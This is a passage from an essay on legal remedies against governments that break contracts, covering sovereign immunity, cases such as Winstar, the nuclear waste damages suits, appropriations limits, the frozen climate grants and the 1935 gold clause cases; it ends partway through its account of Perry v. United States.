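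Britain took longer to let people sue the state as of right and ended up with a similar remedy. Before 1948, someone with a contract claim against the Crown had to bring a petition of right, which could proceed only with royal permission. Ministers advised on that permission and usually allowed it. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 abolished this requirement. It still bars courts from ordering specific performance against the Crown, but they may declare the claimant's rights. The Act also stops creditors from seizing Crown property to enforce a judgment and requires the responsible department to pay.

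### Taking permission back

The right to sue the state depends on the state's consent, which it can withdraw. The US Supreme Court explained the consequences in *Lynch v. United States* (1934). During the First World War, the government sold life and disability insurance to its soldiers. In 1933, to save money in the Depression, Congress repealed the laws behind one kind of policy. The government stopped paying claims, and beneficiaries sued.

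The court held that the policies were contracts and that the rights under them were property, which the Fifth Amendment protects. Congress could not cancel the policies just to reduce spending. Justice Brandeis distinguished them from pensions and similar benefits, which he treated as gifts that Congress could take back. The beneficiaries' right to sue, however, was a privilege that Congress had granted and could withdraw at any time, even if people had paid for their policies while it existed.

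The beneficiaries won because the court read the 1933 law as an attempt to cancel the debt, which was unconstitutional, rather than to end their right to sue. A law that admitted the debt but ended that right might have succeeded. The government would still have owed the money, and officials might have paid voluntarily, but no court would have made them. Congress has the power to end the right to sue, and used it in 1935 to stop further suits by holders of bonds promising payment in gold.

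In Britain, Parliament can abolish both a legal right against the state and the means of enforcing it. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma during the Second World War, and Parliament retrospectively abolished the claim with the War Damage Act 1965. British constitutional law would protect a contract no better, although this case involved a duty to compensate rather than a broken promise.

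### Which court hears a cancelled grant

A government can also make it harder to sue without repealing any law. Since early 2025, federal agencies have cancelled thousands of grants to states, universities and charities. Recipients mostly sued in district court, arguing that the agencies had acted unlawfully and asking judges to restore the grants. The government replied that these were really contract claims for money, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

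In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states persuaded a district judge to block the cancellation of grants for training teachers. In April 2025, the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend that order while the case continued, reasoning that the Administrative Procedure Act probably didn't let a district court enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. In August, the Court considered the cancellation of about $783 million in research grants from the National Institutes of Health. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, concluded that the district court probably could not restore the grants but probably could review the internal guidance that had led the agency to cancel them.

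The government's position has some logic. If a contractor could go to a district court by calling a breach of contract "arbitrary", the limits in the Tucker Act would mean little. But many recipients say the government also violated a statute or the Constitution, and a damages award several years later will not keep a laboratory open. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court let a district court order the government to pay Medicaid money that a statute required, because it considered this specific relief and not damages. Lower courts have had to work out how much of that ruling still applies.

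Federal courts have differed on which disputes over grants a district court can hear and which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In September 2025 a district judge in Boston heard Harvard's claim that the government had cut its research funding in retaliation for protected speech, and ruled for the university. She held that part of its case under the Administrative Procedure Act belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The same month, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent a challenge by climate finance groups to the Court of Federal Claims, although the government had moved the grant money into accounts at Citibank before it tried to cancel the grants. The full court set aside the panel's ruling in December and agreed to rehear the case. In January 2026 the appeals court in Boston let a district court strike down a cap on the overhead costs that research grants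 cover, treating the case as a challenge to a general policy.

The Court of Federal Claims may not hear a claim on the merits either. Its judges have disagreed over whether a grant is a contract, since the recipient may give the government nothing in return. Another statute bars the court from hearing a claim while the claimant has a suit on the same facts pending elsewhere. A recipient that wants both the policy struck down and its money back may have to choose which case to bring first, while the six-year limit runs.

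### Winning abroad and collecting

A creditor can avoid some of these problems by having the contract name a foreign court, whose rules the debtor state can't rewrite. The creditor then has to overcome the state's immunity from suit and, after winning, a separate immunity from seizure. In both the United States and Britain, a state's agreement to be sued doesn't automatically let creditors take its property. Without a valid waiver, both countries generally protect property that a state uses for public purposes. Even when a state has waived its immunity, American law lets creditors seize only property that is in the United States and used there for commercial activity. Central bank reserves and embassies have extra protection.

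The dispute between Argentina and NML Capital, an investment fund, shows how much this second immunity matters. NML held New York-law bonds on which Argentina had defaulted in 2001, and it refused the large reduction that most other creditors accepted in 2005 and 2010. Argentina had agreed in the bonds to be sued in New York. NML won all eleven cases it brought there, but Argentina didn't pay, and by 2014 it owed NML about $2.5 billion.

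NML then looked for Argentine assets to seize. An American appeals court held in 2011 that NML could not take about $100 million that Argentina's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The same year, the UK Supreme Court let NML enforce one of its New York judgments in England, but that only gave NML another judgment to collect. In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship at NML's request. Two months later an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship because warships are immune.

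NML finally succeeded with a court order that interfered with Argentina's payments to other creditors. Argentina had promised in the old bonds to rank them equally with its other foreign debt. A New York judge held that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying the creditors who had accepted its offers while paying NML nothing, and he forbade it to pay them unless it also paid NML. The order also bound the banks that handled the payments. This was close to specific performance, and it gave NML far more leverage than its right to damages had. Argentina still chose to default again in July 2014. A new government settled in 2016, more than 14 years after the original default, agreeing to pay NML and three other large funds about $4.65 billion. The method depended on Argentina having other creditors it wanted to pay, and on their money passing through banks that a New York court could reach.

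A state can also dispute an official's authority to bind it after a creditor has won. allAfrica's *Court Halts Solar Company From Seizing Lesotho's Assets* reports that the German company Frazer Solar won an arbitration award of €50 million against Lesotho over a contract that a minister had signed in 2018. A South African court made the award enforceable in 2020, in proceedings where Lesotho was unrepresented. The company sought Lesotho's water royalties, its stake in a cable company and its embassy's bank account in Brussels. Lesotho said that the minister had no authority to sign and that the cabinet had never approved the contract. In May 2026, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that had dismissed Lesotho's challenge to the award, partly because the lower court had not properly considered whether the contract was lawful.

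## Broken contracts paid for in damages: Winstar and spent nuclear fuel

A claimant with a valid contract and a court willing to hear the case may still lose if the government broke the contract by passing a law. The leading American case on this, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings institutions, or thrifts, had made long-term mortgages at low fixed rates. When market rates rose, many had to pay depositors more than their mortgages earned, and some 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. By 1985, the federal agency that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion in reserves, but its parent agency estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

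Regulators therefore persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing thrifts, mainly by offering favourable accounting. Suppose a failing thrift owed $100 million and had assets worth $80 million. A buyer that took it over for nothing was $20 million worse off. The regulators let the buyer record the $20 million as an asset called supervisory goodwill, count it toward the capital that thrifts had to hold, and write it off slowly over many years. From January 1982 the capital requirement was 3 percent of assets, so $20 million of goodwill could meet the requirement for more than $650 million of assets. The insurer paid no cash for this part of the deal.

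In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting goodwill this way, as part of a general reform of the industry, and many buyers no longer had enough capital. Three of them sued for breach of contract in the cases that became *Winstar*. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of the three, and the third had survived by raising private money.

### Two defences

The government's first defence was the unmistakability doctrine. Courts presume that a government has kept its sovereign powers, including the power to change the law, unless a contract surrenders them in unmistakable terms. In 1986 the Supreme Court had relied on this doctrine to let Congress stop states from withdrawing their employees from Social Security, although earlier agreements had allowed it.

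The second defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government isn't liable for breach of contract when the breach results from a "public and general" law. The standard example is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). One part of the government had sold a man silk, and another part then stopped railways from carrying silk as freight. He lost money because of the delay, but the government owed him nothing, since a private seller would not have been liable for an embargo either.

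Both doctrines have a reasonable purpose, because a government with thousands of contracts could hardly legislate if each one prevented changes to the law. Applied broadly enough, though, they would let Congress escape almost any contract by passing a law in general terms.

The Supreme Court held the government liable by seven votes to two, but the seven did not agree on why. Justice Souter, writing for four justices on this point, read the contracts as a kind of insurance. The regulators had promised that the government would bear the loss if Congress changed the law, not that Congress would leave it alone. Paying damages would leave the 1989 law in force, so the thrifts were not asking the government to surrender a sovereign power, and the unmistakability doctrine did not apply. The doctrine would have applied if the thrifts had sought an order exempting them from the new law, or if the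 damages had amounted to an exemption, as a refund of a new tax would.

The government also argued that regulators had no power to bargain away Congress's right to legislate. Souter replied that, on this reading, they had not tried to, and that they clearly had power to protect buyers against losses from a change in the law.

The same four justices reasoned that the sovereign acts doctrine only puts the government in the position of a private contractor. A private contractor can plead that a new law made performance impossible only if both sides had assumed that no such law would come. Here a change in the capital rules was foreseeable, and the parties had already agreed who would pay if the rules changed. Justice Souter and two others would also have denied the defence because Congress had passed the law partly to get the government out of bad bargains, but Justice O'Connor did not join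 them on that point.

Justice Scalia, joined by two other justices, thought that the unmistakability doctrine would rarely apply under the insurance reading, because almost any contract about future conduct can be redescribed as a promise to pay if the conduct doesn't happen. He applied the doctrine and found that the government had promised in unmistakable terms to regulate these thrifts in a particular way. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, also doubted that the distinction would hold, because claimants could describe their claims as insurance.

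Scalia's argument is logically stronger, but the insurance reading has a large practical advantage because it lets a government make a believable promise about the law without binding later legislatures. Congress can still change the rules, and the promisee gets paid if it does. Because neither reading of the unmistakability doctrine had five votes, a careful promisee would satisfy both by having the contract state expressly that the government will pay for losses caused by a change in the law.

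### Proving the loss

Two lawyers who had litigated banking cases at the Justice Department warned, in a digest of the ruling for the Federalist Society, that it could impose huge liabilities on the United States. But the thrifts still had to prove what the broken promise had cost them.

California Federal Bank took over six failing thrifts in 1981 and 1982, with permission to count more than $600 million of goodwill. A court found the government liable in 1997. The bank then claimed the profits it would have made if Congress had not changed the rules. In *California Federal Bank v. United States*, Judge Bryson (2005) wrote that the bank had to prove that the loss was foreseeable when the parties signed, that it would have made the profits if the government had kept its promise, and that a court could calculate them with reasonable certainty.

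The bank said the new rules had forced it to sell nearly 25,000 adjustable-rate mortgages that would have been very profitable. After a six-week trial, the judge didn't believe the rules had caused the sales. The bank had sold about as many of these mortgages before the breach, and California's property market was in recession. Shrinking may also have helped the bank, which lost $20 million in 1990 with $20 billion in assets but made a profit in 1995 and 1996 with only $15 billion. An economist testifying for the government said that a bank that sells a mortgage at a fair price gives up the income but no longer pays interest on the money it borrowed to hold the mortgage.

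The appeals court upheld the decision in January 2005, more than fifteen years after Congress changed the law. It repeated its earlier remark that no *Winstar* claimant had yet proved lost profits of this kind, and that trying was "largely a waste of time and effort". In an earlier trial the bank had won $23 million for the cost of replacing its lost capital. This was far less than the $600 million in goodwill, but that figure was the amount the government had let the bank count as capital, not the amount the bank lost.

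The trial judge may well have been right that the breach did this bank little harm. But a claimant in that position has to prove how its business would have done under rules that no longer exist, and the government can attribute the loss to any recession or change of strategy since the breach.

### A promise to collect nuclear waste

Owners of nuclear power plants have had more success, because their main loss is the cost of storing fuel that the government should have taken away. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 and a standard contract that the Department of Energy issued in 1983, utilities paid a fee of 0.1 cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours. In return, the department was to begin disposing of their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

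In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent repository. Nevada fought the plan, and the department had nowhere to put the fuel when the 1998 deadline came. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that the department had to begin taking the fuel in 1998 even if it had no repository. In 1997 the court barred the department from using the lack of a repository to excuse its delay, but declined to order it to collect the fuel, because the contract offered the utilities a potentially adequate remedy. In 2000 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that the department had breached its contract with every utility.

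The department says it still intends to perform, so courts treat the breach as partial and continuing. A utility can recover only the costs it has already incurred, so it has to sue again as new costs accrue. In *NorthStar Vermont Yankee, LLC v. United States* (Court of Federal Claims, 2024), the owner of a closed Vermont plant claimed $191 million for 2014 to 2018 in its third round of litigation.

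Three New England companies, known as the Yankees, have dismantled their plants and stay in business only to look after the fuel. Their first round of litigation included a seven-week trial on damages in 2004 and was still on appeal in 2012, according to *Yankee Atomic Elec. Co. v. United States* (2012) on Justia. To determine damages, the court had to consider what would have happened without the breach, including how fast the department would have collected fuel and whether utilities would have traded places in the queue.

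On 4 September 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld the Yankee companies' fifth award, $145 million for 2017 to 2021, or nearly $10 million a year for each site. The government had argued that it should pay nothing because the trust funds for closing the plants had earned about $185 million over the same years (Bureaucracy Times, *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach*, 2026). The court rejected this argument because the gains had not reduced the cost of storage and any money left in the trusts must eventually go back to electricity customers. Connecticut Yankee had already asked for a sixth round of damages in April (Lotshaw, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*, 2026).

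The utilities did eventually stop paying for a service they were not receiving. In November 2013 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered the department to propose cutting the fee to zero, because the department could not justify the fee without a current disposal plan. Collection stopped in May 2014.

### The bill so far

The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports that the government had paid $12.2 billion by 30 September 2025, $8.9 billion of it to utilities that had settled and $3.3 billion to those that had won final judgments. Eight other judgments awarded nothing, and 16 cases were still pending. The department expected to owe another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, which would bring the total to between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion.

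These estimates could easily prove too low, because they assume that Congress will change the law to allow a central storage site and provide enough money for it. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* reports that such a site, if the department builds it, would open by 2046. The remaining liability is not shrinking much as the government pays. A year earlier the estimate was $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, so the lower figure has risen by $1 billion and the upper one has barely moved.

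### Why the fuel is still there

Almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at utility sites, according to Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*. In theory, damages should encourage a party to perform whenever performing is cheaper than paying, but only if whoever decides also bears the cost. Here the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court judgments, and not from the Department of Energy's budget. No programme at the department loses money when a utility wins, and Congress doesn't have to vote for each payment. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, which argues for changing the system, also points out that taxpayers bear the cost.

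Taxpayers hardly notice the cost either. Spread over the years since 1998, $12.2 billion is about $440 million a year, or a little over a dollar per American. But a repository burdens one state, whose politicians have strong reason to oppose it. The utilities recover much of their storage cost and no longer pay the fee, so they have less reason to press for a solution than they did in 1998.

The department also couldn't perform the contracts by itself, because Yucca Mountain needs money from Congress. The first Trump administration asked for funds three years running and Congress refused, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025, since updated). Nobody has requested or provided any since. In January 2026 the department invited states to volunteer as hosts for nuclear campuses that might include storage or disposal. The fund built from the utilities' fees held about $51.4 billion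 at the end of September 2025. A Department of Energy summary shows that only $11.7 million from it went to other waste programme activities that year.

Charging damages to the department's own budget might not have changed much, because the department needed Congress and a willing state to solve the problem. It could also have taken money from the staff working on it. A penalty that fell on Congress might have worked better, but it is unclear whether any plausible sum would have overcome Nevada's opposition.

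The department remains liable under its old contracts, and that liability seems to have led it to promise less in new ones. Since the 2000s it has used an amended contract for new reactors. Nuclear News' *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says* (2026) explains that the department can wait up to ten years after a reactor's licence expires before accepting its fuel, which could be 70 years after the reactor starts. New clauses also appear to limit what the government owes if it misses that date. Bowen and Ponangi conclude that the contract gives "little to no assurance" that the government will ever take the fuel.

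### When money is enough

Suing for damages works tolerably well for a utility that mainly wants its storage costs back. The utility has to wait and pay lawyers, but it can recover most of a well-documented expense from a solvent debtor, even when Congress has done nothing to keep the original promise. A promisee owed a fixed sum of money is in a better position, because it doesn't have to prove lost profits or estimate how a business would have done if the government had kept its promise.

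Delay can still be expensive. The Court of Federal Claims can normally add interest to an award only if a contract or statute expressly provides for it. At 3 percent inflation, $100 paid ten years late without interest is worth about $74 in the money of the year it was due. A contract can provide for interest, and it can also fix the damages for a breach in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Fixing the damages in advance might have spared California Federal its six-week trial.

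Such clauses are less useful to someone who needs the promised thing itself. The thrifts that regulators liquidated could recover money but not their businesses. The Yankee nuclear companies have won five rounds of damages but still can't close their sites, because no court has ordered the government to take the fuel.

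## Who releases the money: legislative control of payments

The nuclear utilities collected their damages because Congress had agreed in advance to pay judgments like theirs. Without such an agreement, a court can find that the US government owes money, but the Treasury may not pay it, because the Constitution's Appropriations Clause provides that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ...". English goldsmiths had met the same obstacle in the Bankers' Case. They won a final judgment against the Crown in 1700 but still depended on Parliament for the money.

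The US government sued James Reeside, a mail contractor, but the jury found that the government owed him $188,496. After he died, his widow Mary asked the courts to order the Treasury Secretary to credit the sum and pay it. The Supreme Court refused in *Reeside v. Walker* (1851). It said that no officer could pay her without an appropriation, however much money the Treasury held and whether she had a verdict, a judgment or neither. She would have to petition Congress.

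*OPM v. Richmond* (1990) concerned a much smaller sum. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office described a rule that Congress had already replaced. He worked overtime as a school bus driver, earned more than the new rule allowed and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court ruled against him, as it had against the Idaho wheat farmers, this time by seven to two. It reasoned that Congress had appropriated money only for the pensions its statute allowed, and that an official's bad advice could not authorize any other payment.

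The Antideficiency Act applies the same principle to officials before they sign anything. Unless another law permits it, they may not spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or commit money before Congress appropriates it. A knowing violation is a crime. These limits are a serious problem for guarantees, because a guarantor doesn't know how much it will have to pay. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two makers of the herbicide Agent Orange argued that the government had implicitly promised to reimburse them for what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because such an open-ended promise would have violated the Act, so a contracting officer was unlikely to have made one. An agency that wants to give an open-ended guarantee needs Congress to authorise it.

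### From annual votes to the Judgment Fund

Petitions to Congress for payment grew sixfold between the early 1790s and the 1830s, according to the Center for Law and Public Trust's *Patching Up “America’s Deepest Pocket”*. Even after courts took over these claims, officials reported the judgments to Congress each year, and claimants waited for Congress to appropriate the money.

Congress could have refused to fund court judgments against the government, but it almost never did. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* cites a 1933 study that found only 15 judgments in the preceding 70 years for which Congress had not appropriated money. This record is good but somewhat flattering, because Congress also decided which claims the courts could hear and could exclude those it didn't want to pay.

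In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund, partly to pay claimants sooner and so reduce the interest that built up on some awards. The fund has no fixed budget, so it can pay whatever the judgments total. At first it covered only judgments of up to $100,000, but Congress removed that limit in 1977.

The Treasury applies the four tests listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (*31 C.F.R. § 256.1*). The award must be final, it must be for money, one of the statutes named in the fund's own law must provide for its payment, and no other source of funds can legally pay it. For the last test, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, treats a source as available even when it is empty, so the claimant may have to wait for Congress to refill it. The fund also creates no new rights to payment. Richmond could not use it because he had no valid claim under the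 pension statute.

Congress can amend the fund by ordinary legislation, and a dispute in 2026 has given it a reason to do so. The fund also pays settlements that the Justice Department negotiates, including settlements of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. In May the Trump administration announced that it would use the fund to pay $1.8 billion to people who said the government had prosecuted them for political reasons. Members of both parties objected, and the administration says it has dropped the plan. Several bills now in Congress would bar payments to the president and, in some versions, to relatives and senior officials. These bills are meant to prevent self-dealing, but Congress could exclude an unpopular class of creditors with an equally short bill. Those creditors would keep their judgments but would have to wait for Congress to vote on paying them, as almost all creditors did before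 1956.

### An unfunded promise to insurers

A government can owe a debt even if the legislature has not appropriated money to pay it. This distinction was worth about $12 billion to health insurers in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020).

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new insurance markets, and insurers had to set premiums without knowing how ill their customers would be. For the first three years, 2014 to 2016, the government agreed to share the risk. Under the Act, it "shall pay" half of an insurer's costs between 103 and 108 percent of a target based on its premiums, and 80 percent of any costs above that. An insurer with a target of $100 million and costs of $112 million would therefore receive half of $5 million plus 80 percent of $4 million, or $5.7 million. Insurers with unexpectedly low costs had to pay in on the same scale.

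The Act didn't appropriate any money for these payments, and far more insurers lost money than made it. For 2014 the government owed about $2.87 billion and had collected only $362 million, so it paid insurers 12.6 cents on the dollar. Congress could have appropriated the rest, but in three successive annual spending laws it barred the agency that ran the programme from using its main sources of money to pay insurers.

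The Federal Circuit read the spending laws as suspending the promise. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one, holding that the words "shall pay" had created an obligation that didn't depend on an appropriation. The spending laws had cut off some sources of money without cancelling the debt, and the Court does not lightly assume that Congress has repealed a law by implication. It relied on an 1886 case in which Congress had set the salary of its minister to Haiti at $7,500 a year, then appropriated only $5,000, and the minister recovered the difference. The Court also held that the insurers could sue under the Tucker Act, and once they had judgments, the Judgment Fund could pay them.

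Justice Alito objected in dissent that Congress had never given the insurers a right to sue, and that the Court was forcing the public to bail out companies that had taken a business risk. His objection partly reflects what Congress wanted by 2014, since it had voted three times to block the money. But the insurers had set their premiums under the earlier law, which Congress had never voted to repeal.

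The ruling gives less protection against a legislature that explicitly blocks payment. In *United States v. Dickerson* (1940), Congress had forbidden the use of money from that year's spending law "or any other Act" for soldiers' re-enlistment bonuses, and the Court held that Congress had suspended the bonuses themselves. The insurers were also lucky that Congress did not restrict the Judgment Fund. Even so, they waited until 2020 for a ruling on payments first due in 2015, and some small insurers had closed by then.

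### Promises subject to appropriations

Officials often avoid this kind of liability by promising to pay "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress then provides nothing, the government hasn't broken its promise, so the promisee bears the risk that Congress will change its mind.

The phrase "subject to appropriations" protects the government less when Congress provides some money but too little. Under a 1975 law, Native American tribes can take over running federal services such as policing, and the government must pay their administrative costs in full, subject to appropriations. From 1994 to 2001, Congress capped the total for all tribes, and the Interior Department paid between 77 and 92 percent of what they were due. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), the Supreme Court held five to four that the government owed each tribe the full amount.

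Suppose three tribes each have a contract for $40 million and Congress appropriates up to $100 million for all three. On the majority's reasoning, money was legally available for each contract because the appropriation could pay any one tribe in full, and a tribe didn't have to keep track of what the department had promised the others. Each tribe can recover its full $40 million, and the Judgment Fund pays the $20 million shortfall. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought this made the cap pointless, since an appropriation is no longer available once the department has spent it.

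The majority replied that Congress could cap each contract separately if it wanted to limit what the government owed. A promisee whose contract has this clause is therefore safer sharing a large appropriation with many others than having its own budget line, because Congress can cut that line without creating a debt. The tribes later settled for $940 million, and since 2016 Congress has funded these costs through an open-ended appropriation.

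### Full faith and credit

Many statutes on federal loan guarantees pledge the "full faith and credit" of the United States. Attorneys General have advised since the 1950s that a guarantee binds the United States even without this pledge, provided Congress authorised the agency to give the guarantee and the agency did so properly. The pledge mainly removes doubt about whether the whole government backs the debt, or just one agency with a limited budget. Some statutes add a more useful clause, which bars the government from disputing a guarantee once a lender holds it, except for fraud or misrepresentation. This protects the lender from a later argument that the borrower was never eligible.

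Lenders also care whether the guarantee has conditions. Under US bank capital rules, a $100 million loan to an ordinary company requires at least $8 million of capital. A conditional federal guarantee of the whole loan lowers that to $1.6 million, and an unconditional one lowers it to zero.

A pledge of credit does not itself appropriate the money needed to honor it. Before the 1990s, Congress could let agencies guarantee loans at almost no cost in the current budget and leave later Congresses to pay for the defaults. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 generally requires an appropriation for the expected cost before an agency gives a new guarantee. That cost is the present value of the government's expected payments minus its expected fees and recoveries.

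If the government guarantees 100 loans of $100 million each, and expects ten to default and to recover $60 million from each of those, its expected loss is 10 × $40 million = $400 million. Fees of $1 million per loan reduce this to $300 million, ignoring discounting. Congress appropriates the $300 million at the start, and the money goes into a Treasury account along with the fees. If 15 loans default, the loss is $600 million and the account is $200 million short. A permanent appropriation in the Act covers the shortfall, so lenders don't have to wait for a vote.

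This arrangement probably does more for a lender than the pledge of full faith and credit, because a later Congress would have to act to stop the payment, whereas it could stop payment on an ordinary unfunded promise by doing nothing. But the reserve remains in the Treasury, and Congress could still repeal the permanent appropriation. The lender would then have to sue, as the health insurers did.

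### Grant money at Citibank

A promisee who distrusts the Treasury might want the money moved elsewhere in advance. The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund was a large, though imperfect, test of whether this works. Congress appropriated $27 billion for it in 2022, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded $20 billion of that to eight nonprofits to finance clean energy projects. The money went into accounts at Citibank.

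In early 2025 the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, accused the recipients of mismanagement and possible fraud, froze the accounts, and terminated the grants on 11 March. Judge Tanya Chutkan found that the government had offered no evidence of fraud when asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026). In April she blocked the terminations and ordered Citibank to release money, but the appeals court put the release on hold the next day.

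In July 2025 Congress repealed the section of the 2022 law that created the programme and took back its "unobligated balances", meaning money the agency had not yet legally committed. The agency had already committed the grants at Citibank by then.

The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case, *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), and ruled on 4 August 2026. Six of the ten judges upheld the block on the terminations. The 2022 law made the spending mandatory, and they concluded that the agency had probably violated it by cancelling grants solely because it disagreed with the policy. The chief judge would have joined them if Congress had not repealed the section. The court divided five to five on the rest of Chutkan's order, which leaves that part standing but sets no precedent.

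The judges also split evenly on whether, after the repeal, the 2022 law still limits the agency's power to cancel these grants or only the grant agreements do. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* explains why this could decide the case. If only the agreements bind the agency, the recipients have a contract claim and would probably have to take it to the Court of Federal Claims, where they could win only money. A coalition including 22 states has already sued there over $7 billion in grants from another part of the programme, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland Clean Energy Center v. United States*.

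The ruling covers only what happens while the case continues, so none of this is final. The EPA and Citibank asked the Supreme Court on 2 November to review the ruling. By 3 December the Court had not said whether it would, and the money was still frozen (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). About $16 billion is at stake (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*).

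Moving the money helped the recipients legally but has helped them very little in practice. Congress took back only uncommitted funds, and five judges thought the repeal probably didn't affect grants the agency had already paid out. But Citibank held the accounts as a financial agent of the United States, and it stopped paying when the government wanted it to. Two of the recipients have laid off most of their staff, and a third asked the agency to close its $940 million award, according to Energy Central's *Billions in Climate Grants, Frozen for a Year, Are Back in Court*. The Coalition for Green Capital had more protection for the money it had withdrawn before the appeals court's hold began. The Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* records an October ruling that the hold doesn't apply to those funds. A custodian that took no instructions from the government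 would have been a better test of whether moving money protects recipients.

### When the executive will not spend

A president may refuse to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president withhold funds for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel them, and requires the president to release the funds if Congress doesn't cancel them. It is less clear whether the people who expected the money can enforce that requirement.

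Two Supreme Court rulings on foreign aid suggest that it matters a great deal whether a promisee has already done its part. In March 2025 the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that the government pay nearly $2 billion for work that aid groups and contractors had already completed. In September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion that Congress had appropriated for future aid, reasoning that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 probably prevents private groups from suing to enforce such appropriations. Both rulings were preliminary. The groups in the second case wanted the government to spend money it had not yet promised to anyone in particular, so a promisee with a signed contract is in a stronger position.

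Delay is still dangerous for anyone who needs money from a particular appropriation, because appropriations usually expire. Once one expires, the agency can't make new commitments from it, even if a court later finds that it should have. In September 2026, cities and groups that had won a ruling against the cancellation of nearly $3 billion in environmental grants had to go back and ask the judge to preserve the funding during the government's appeal, as Briseño (2026) reports in *Cities, Groups Ask Judge To Keep $3B EPA Grant Funding Alive*. A claimant who wants only damages doesn't face this deadline, because the Judgment Fund has no expiry date.

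## A broken promise with no remedy: the 1935 gold clause cases

Instead of trying to avoid payment, as in the cases so far, a government can reduce the value of the dollar and then pay every dollar it owes. American lenders protected themselves against this with a gold clause, which entitled them to gold coin of a fixed weight or its value in paper money. The clause became standard in long-term contracts after the high inflation of the Civil War era, and from 1910 a federal statute required it in new government bonds. Dam (1983) recounts in *From the Gold Clause Cases to the Gold Commission* that Franklin Roosevelt called the promise of gold a covenant during the 1932 presidential campaign. Congress cancelled that promise seven months after his election.

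### Leaving gold

Roosevelt planned to raise farm prices partly by lowering the dollar's value in gold. In April 1933 he ordered people to sell their gold to the government at the official price of $20.67 an ounce and stopped most gold exports. In May Congress authorised him to cut the dollar's gold content by up to half.

Gold clauses made this plan dangerous for debtors. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) cites official estimates that the clauses covered $100 billion of private debt and $20 billion of government debt, when national income was about $66 billion. Under the clauses, the eventual devaluation would have increased these debts by 69 percent in paper dollars. A railway whose income had collapsed in the Depression could not have paid the increase.

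On 5 June 1933 Congress passed a joint resolution that declared gold clauses against public policy. Debtors could pay dollar for dollar in any legal tender, under old contracts as well as new ones, and the same rule applied to the government's own bonds. A month earlier, the Treasury had issued more than $550 million of notes promising payment in gold coin. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official gold price to $35 an ounce.

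Creditors sued, and the Supreme Court decided four cases on 18 February 1935, each by five votes to four. Two of them, including *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.*, concerned railway bonds. The majority held that private contracts are subject to Congress's power over money, so Congress could cancel clauses that interfered with that power.

*Nortz v. United States* concerned $106,300 of gold certificates, which were in effect receipts for gold coin held at the Treasury. The government had made holders exchange them for ordinary currency. The majority reasoned that Nortz had lost nothing, because if he had received the gold, he would have had to hand it back to the Treasury for the same currency.

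### Perry's bond

The fourth case tested the government's own promise. John Perry, who argued the case himself, owned a $10,000 Liberty bond that the government had issued in 1918 to pay for the First World War. The bond promised to pay principal and interest in "United States gold coin of the present standard of value". The Treasury called the bond for repayment in April 1934. When Perry presented it in May and asked for gold, the Treasury offered him $10,000 in paper money.

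In 1918 a dollar was 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure. Since January 1934 it had been 15 5/21 grains of the same purity. The old weight was 1.693125 times the new one, so Perry asked for $16,931.25 for his $10,000 bond. The price of gold had risen by about the same ratio, from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. The Treasury's $10,000 was worth only 59 percent of the gold promised in the bond.

In a contract to pay money later, the creditor normally bears the risk that the money will lose value. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perry v. United States* (1935), Perry argued that the government had taken over that risk when it wrote a gold clause into its bond. He said it now wanted to pass back to him a loss that it had caused by devaluing the dollar.

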